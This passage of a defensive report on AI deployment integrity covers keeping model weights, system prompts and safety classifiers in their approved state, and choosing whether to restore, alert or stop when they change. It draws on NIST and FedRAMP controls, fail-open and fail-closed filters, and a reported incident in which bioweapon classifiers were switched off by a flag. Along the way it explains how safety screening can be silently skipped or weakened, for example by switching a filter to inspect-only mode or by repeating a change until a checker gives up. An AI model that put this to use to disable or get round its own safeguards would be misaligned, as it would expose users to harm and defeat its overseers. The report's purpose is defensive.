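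Human attackers can do this to real organisations too. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained domain-level control at two organisations that run critical infrastructure. This means they controlled the system that manages each network's accounts and computers. Only one of the two organisations detected the initial break-in.

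### Keys and copies at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have published little about who signs their weights, how many people have to agree, or where they keep good copies. Their public commitments on security are mostly about theft. When Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed measures such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how much data could leave its systems. OpenAI says it scaled up tests of its safeguards and security controls after preliminary results for Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Neither company's statement describes a protected baseline for restoring a model.

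Measures against theft help only partly against tampering. Requiring two people for access makes it harder for one employee to copy or alter the weights. A limit on outgoing data makes it harder to steal a 1 TB model, but does nothing against alteration, because the changes are sent in rather than out. Fogel and colleagues planted hidden behaviour by changing only 0.019% of a model's parameters, which would be 190 MB of a 1 TB model with one-byte parameters.

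Each spare copy of a model's weights is another that could be stolen, but restoration needs at least one copy that an intruder in the main network can't reach. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, recommends that laboratories keep all copies on a small number of closely controlled systems. Encryption makes it safer to keep a copy elsewhere. A laboratory can store an encrypted copy with another company, which could lose the copy but couldn't read it. The storage can be set to refuse deletions for a fixed period, and the laboratory can divide the decryption key among several people.

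The manifest has no such conflict, because it isn't secret. A laboratory can put it in a public log, print its hash on paper, and give copies to customers and auditors. Somebody who altered both the weights and the laboratory's own copy of the manifest would still have to alter all the other copies to avoid detection.

Keeping a second cache nearby makes restoration faster. A server can reload 1 TB from a nearby machine in 100 seconds at 10 GB/s, while reloading it from a distant store at 0.1 GB/s would take nearly three hours. The nearby cache doesn't need strong protection against tampering as long as the checker compares every copy with the manifest before using it.

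For a downloaded model, the publisher's site can serve as the distant copy, as long as the publisher keeps the old version available and the user has recorded its hash. A company that fine-tunes the model has to keep its own distant copy.

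## Restoring, stopping or raising an alarm

If an operator has a manifest it can trust and a good spare copy within reach, a checker can restore the approved bytes. The seventh condition is that restoring them is the right response. Windows File Protection was designed to restore any changed file on its list, which was usually right when a badly written installer had overwritten a system library. Restoring is less likely to be right for an AI system, where the change might come from a disk fault, an intruder or a colleague's hurried fix.

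When a hash doesn't match, the operator has at least four possible responses:

- restore silently, leaving at most a log entry like event 64001 in Windows;
- restore and alert, so that somebody investigates after the repair;
- stop serving until somebody has fixed the altered component;
- alert and wait, leaving the altered component in use until a person decides what to do.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 requests per second, and somebody changes its system prompt without approval at three in the morning. If a checker restores the prompt within five seconds, the change affects about 500 answers. If the checker only alerts an engineer, who takes half an hour to log in, read the change and decide what to do, the change affects 180,000 answers. Stopping the service for that half hour prevents those bad answers, but leaves 180,000 requests unanswered.

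### The case for automatic restoration

Those figures are the main argument for automatic restoration. It is fast, keeps the service available and works when nobody is on duty. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the change, which is an advantage when the change is to a model's weights. In a draft guide on damaged data, NIST likewise argues that a quick, accurate and thorough response can save an organisation time, whether the cause is malicious software or an honest mistake.

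Waiting for a person can go badly if nobody sets a time limit. For example, the Windows servers had no file protection until an administrator logged on at the console. Microsoft notes that people could still use these servers in the meantime, so the servers would have seemed healthy.

### What the standards require

The main US government standard, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, doesn't specify which of the four responses to use. One of its safeguards, or controls, is SI-7, which covers the integrity of software, firmware and information. SI-7 requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes and to act when they find one, but leaves a blank for the organisation to fill in with the actions it will take.

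SI-7(5), an optional enhancement to SI-7, covers automatic responses to integrity violations. The organisation can have the system shut down, restart or apply other safeguards. NIST's examples include reversing the change, halting the system and triggering an alert. The enhancement also allows different responses for different types of information, so an operator could restore a prompt but stop a server whose weights have changed.

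Two other enhancements make silent restoration hard to justify. SI-7(2) calls for automatic notification of named staff, and SI-7(7) calls for the organisation's incident response to cover unauthorised changes. NIST says that records of these events help people recognise what an adversary has been doing over a long period, and may support legal action.

Related controls give some support to both stopping and waiting. *IR-4 Incident Handling*, a copy of another NIST control, describes disabling a system automatically after a security violation, but says organisations should consider whether this conflicts with their need to keep operating. Tenable's *Automated Response to Suspicious Events* reproduces older NIST wording that calls for the least disruptive action that will end a suspicious event. That action may just be a request for a human response.

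These enhancements are optional unless they are required by a programme such as FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the US government. FedRAMP sorts its requirements into classes. Its *System and Information Integrity* applies SI-7 itself and the link to incident response to Classes C and D, but automatic notification and automatic response only to Class D. A Class C service could therefore detect a change, handle it as an incident and leave every repair to its staff.

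### Self-healing configuration tools

Automatic restoration is already an ordinary option in software companies use to run their servers. Argo CD, an open-source tool for managing programs on Kubernetes, uses a written description of how the system should be set up as its baseline. Engineers keep this description in Git, which records every version of a set of files. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* explains how the tool can update the live system whenever the description changes.

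If somebody alters the live system directly, a separate Argo CD option called self-healing returns it to the description, by default after five seconds. An operator could use self-healing to guard a classifier's threshold by keeping the threshold in the description. But anyone who can change the description can change the baseline, unless the operator also requires a signature.

Argo CD leaves self-healing off by default, probably because engineers sometimes change a live system on purpose. By default, it also doesn't delete a component just because it is no longer in the description. Even with automatic deletion turned on, it won't remove every component of an application unless the operator specifically allows this. A checker for AI systems could similarly refuse to "restore" a blank system prompt or an empty list of classifiers, since either is more likely to be a mistake in the baseline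 than a decision to run without them.

### Objections and remedies

Automatic restoration removes the change but leaves the intruder in place. A quick repair may also alert the intruder to the checker, which they can then try to disable. Silent restoration is worst because staff don't know there is an intruder to look for. The remedy is to treat each unexplained mismatch as an incident and keep it open after the repair until someone has found the cause and replaced any stolen credentials, as AWS did after the Amazon Q release. Investigators may sometimes prefer to leave the change in place and watch, but a public service would keep giving altered answers in the meantime.

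Restoration can also destroy evidence. Windows File Protection copied the approved file over the altered one, so an investigator might learn from the log which file had changed but could no longer examine what the installer had put there. A checker can avoid this by moving the altered file somewhere safe before restoring the approved one. The soul-guardian tool, which restores some of an agent's files and only raises an alert about others, can quarantine altered files. ClawHub warns that the quarantined files may contain sensitive prompts and memories, so the user should restrict who can read them.

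Saving a copy of an altered prompt takes almost no time, but saving 1 TB of altered weights at 10 GB/s takes 100 seconds, the same time as reloading the good ones. If the checker has a separate hash for each layer, it can save only the layers that don't match. If one layer in a hundred doesn't match, that means saving about 10 GB, which takes one second. If the change is in accelerator memory, the operator has to save it before restarting the server, because the restart erases it.

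A third problem is that the checker may undo an emergency fix. For example, it could have undone the prompt change OpenAI made late on a Sunday night to make GPT-4o less flattering. Argo CD has a version of this problem because it doesn't allow a rollback while automatic updating is on. An engineer who needs last week's version has to turn off automatic updating first or put the old description back into Git as the newest one.

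Keyholders can approve a list of older versions in advance, but OpenAI's Sunday prompt was new text, so it couldn't have been on that list. An operator could give the engineer on duty a key that approves a new prompt for only 24 hours. If the usual signers haven't confirmed the prompt by then, the checker restores the baseline. NIST describes a similar arrangement for systems that check their inputs. Only authorised people can override the check, and the organisation audits each override.

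Turning the checker off is simpler, but an engineer may forget to turn it back on, and Code Red II exploited this kind of off switch. For users who don't want soul-guardian to overwrite files automatically, ClawHub suggests a mode that sends alerts without restoring anything. This is safer than turning the tool off because it still reports changes.

The last objection is that automatic restoration can cause loops. Suppose a deployment script sets a classifier's threshold to 0.6 every time it runs, while the signed baseline contains 0.5. The script and the checker will keep undoing each other's changes. With a five-second delay, this could happen up to 17,280 times a day, and the threshold would be wrong for much of that time. An intruder who keeps repeating a change can cause the same loop.

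The usual remedy is to limit retries. In Argo CD's example settings, the tool retries a failed update five times, waiting 5 seconds before the first retry and doubling the wait each time, for a total wait of 155 seconds. This helps when the update can't finish, but not with the threshold, because every restoration succeeds and the script then reverses it. For that case, the operator needs a separate count of how often the same item has changed back after being restored.

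If the checker gave up after three restorations, an intruder could make the change a fourth time and keep it. For a safety setting, it would be better for the system to stop serving at that point and alert someone, although an intruder could then shut the service down by repeating the change.

### Failing open and failing closed

A safety classifier can also be unavailable because it has crashed, lost its network connection or become too slow. The system fails open if it then lets requests through unscreened, and fails closed if it blocks them. Some providers have chosen to fail open and others to fail closed.

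Google sells a filter called Model Armor that screens prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, if the filter is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, the platform skips the screening and continues with the request. Google warns that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses. Some configuration mistakes instead make the request fail, such as naming a filter template that doesn't exist in the region.

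Another Google service lets the customer choose whether the same filter fails open or closed, and Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* gives failing closed as the default. LiteLLM's *Model Armor* gives the same default for LiteLLM, which passes requests from a company's applications to AI models. The same filter can therefore fail open or closed depending on the product that calls it.

Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as it stood in October 2024, describes a filter for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud that failed open. If the filter was down or too slow, the user still got an answer, and the accompanying data included an error message saying that the content had not been filtered. An application could check for that message and withhold the answer, which would make the whole system fail closed, but its developer had to know to do this. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*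 warns that an answer without a block notice doesn't prove that the screening ran, and advises developers to record skipped or failed screening separately from messages that passed.

Failing closed causes visible outages. On 6 April 2026, a configuration change at AssemblyAI, a speech-to-text company, stopped its content safety feature from working. According to AssemblyAI's *Pre-recorded STT requests that include Content Moderation failing* (2026), every transcription job on recorded audio that used the feature failed for 112 minutes, until the company reversed the change. One such outage a year would make a service unavailable about 0.02% of the time. If a service receiving 100 requests per second instead failed open for 112 minutes, it would let through 672,000 unscreened requests.

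An unscreened service looks normal from outside, so it can go unscreened for far longer than 112 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

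The cause was a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually had a Claude model read everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but The Next Web reports that the company now considers it more likely that similar undiscovered problems exist.

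An ordinary fail-closed rule might not have helped, because the flag made the system skip the classifiers and none of them had crashed. Their files could also have matched a signed manifest for all eleven months. To catch a gap like this, the system has to treat any message without a verdict as a failure, whatever the reason. Even a daily comparison of exchange and verdict counts should have exposed a difference of 400,000.

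An altered classifier is harder to notice than a missing one because it still returns verdicts. Model Armor, for example, has a mode that inspects messages without blocking them. If somebody switched it from blocking to inspecting, it would still run properly but let every harmful message through. Neither failure rule applies until a check of the settings finds the change, so the operator should set the system to treat a classifier that fails its integrity check as missing.

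Operators can also test the classifier directly. NIST's control SI-6 calls for organisations to verify that their security functions work, alert somebody if they don't, and then shut down, restart or take another action. FedRAMP requires this for Classes C and D, but doesn't assign NIST's separate control on fail-safe procedures to any class. An operator could test a classifier this way by regularly sending a harmful test message along every route to the model and confirming that the system blocks it. Such a test on the contractor platforms would probably have found Anthropic's gap.

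Whether to fail closed depends on what the classifier is meant to stop. A homework assistant can probably run for an hour without its swearing filter. A single unscreened answer about biological weapons might matter, and nobody can recall it once a user has read it. Anthropic has accepted a lot of unnecessary blocking in biology. It deliberately launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

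That launch suggests a compromise for outages. If the precise classifier fails, the system could use a cruder filter that blocks anything resembling biology and keep answering other questions. The cruder filter would need to run separately so that a single fault wouldn't disable both.

### How long restoration takes

The right response also depends on how long the repair takes. At 10 GB/s:

- a 10 KB system prompt takes a millionth of a second to copy, so in practice the delay comes from the disk or network;
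- an 8 GB classifier takes 0.8 seconds, plus the time it needs to start;
- 1 TB of weights takes 100 seconds per server.

Checking the restored weights adds about 6 seconds if eight accelerators share the hashing, but 500 seconds on a single CPU, which is five times as long as the copying takes.

A company with twenty servers can easily take one altered server out of service, and the other nineteen each handle about 5% more traffic until it returns. If all twenty have been altered and share one 10 GB/s connection to the cache, reloading them one after another takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

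The company then has to decide what the waiting servers should do. If each server normally answers 100 requests per second, letting them answer until their turn comes means the altered weights produce 1.9 million more answers, and another 200,000 requests go unanswered while servers reload. Stopping all twenty at once and bringing each back as soon as it is ready prevents any more altered answers, but leaves 2.1 million requests unanswered.

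The number of altered servers is also a clue to the cause. A fault in one server's disk or memory should affect only that server. If the same change appears on all twenty, somebody or something probably made it centrally and may also have had access to the spare copies. The company should then check the cache and the manifest before it reloads anything.

### A response for each component

The table assumes that the checker saves the altered copy before restoring and that the operator has a signed path for emergency changes.

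| What has changed | Better-supported response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on one server | Stop that server, restore it and alert | The other servers can carry its traffic for the 100 seconds or so that a reload takes |
| Weights on every server | Stop serving and alert; restore once somebody has checked the cache and manifest | A central change suggests an intruder or a faulty release, and the spare copies may be affected too |
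| Safety classifier, its threshold or its routing | Block the requests it should screen, restore, alert, and reopen after it passes a test | Nobody can recall an unscreened answer, and the reload is short |
| System prompt | Restore and alert; stop serving if the same change keeps coming back | The repair is almost instant, and a person can read the saved change afterwards |

Silent restoration isn't the best choice in any of these rows. It suits frequent faults that nobody caused, such as the single flipped bits that error-correcting memory repairs. Even then, the operator should count them, because a sudden rise could mean that a chip is failing or somebody is causing the faults.
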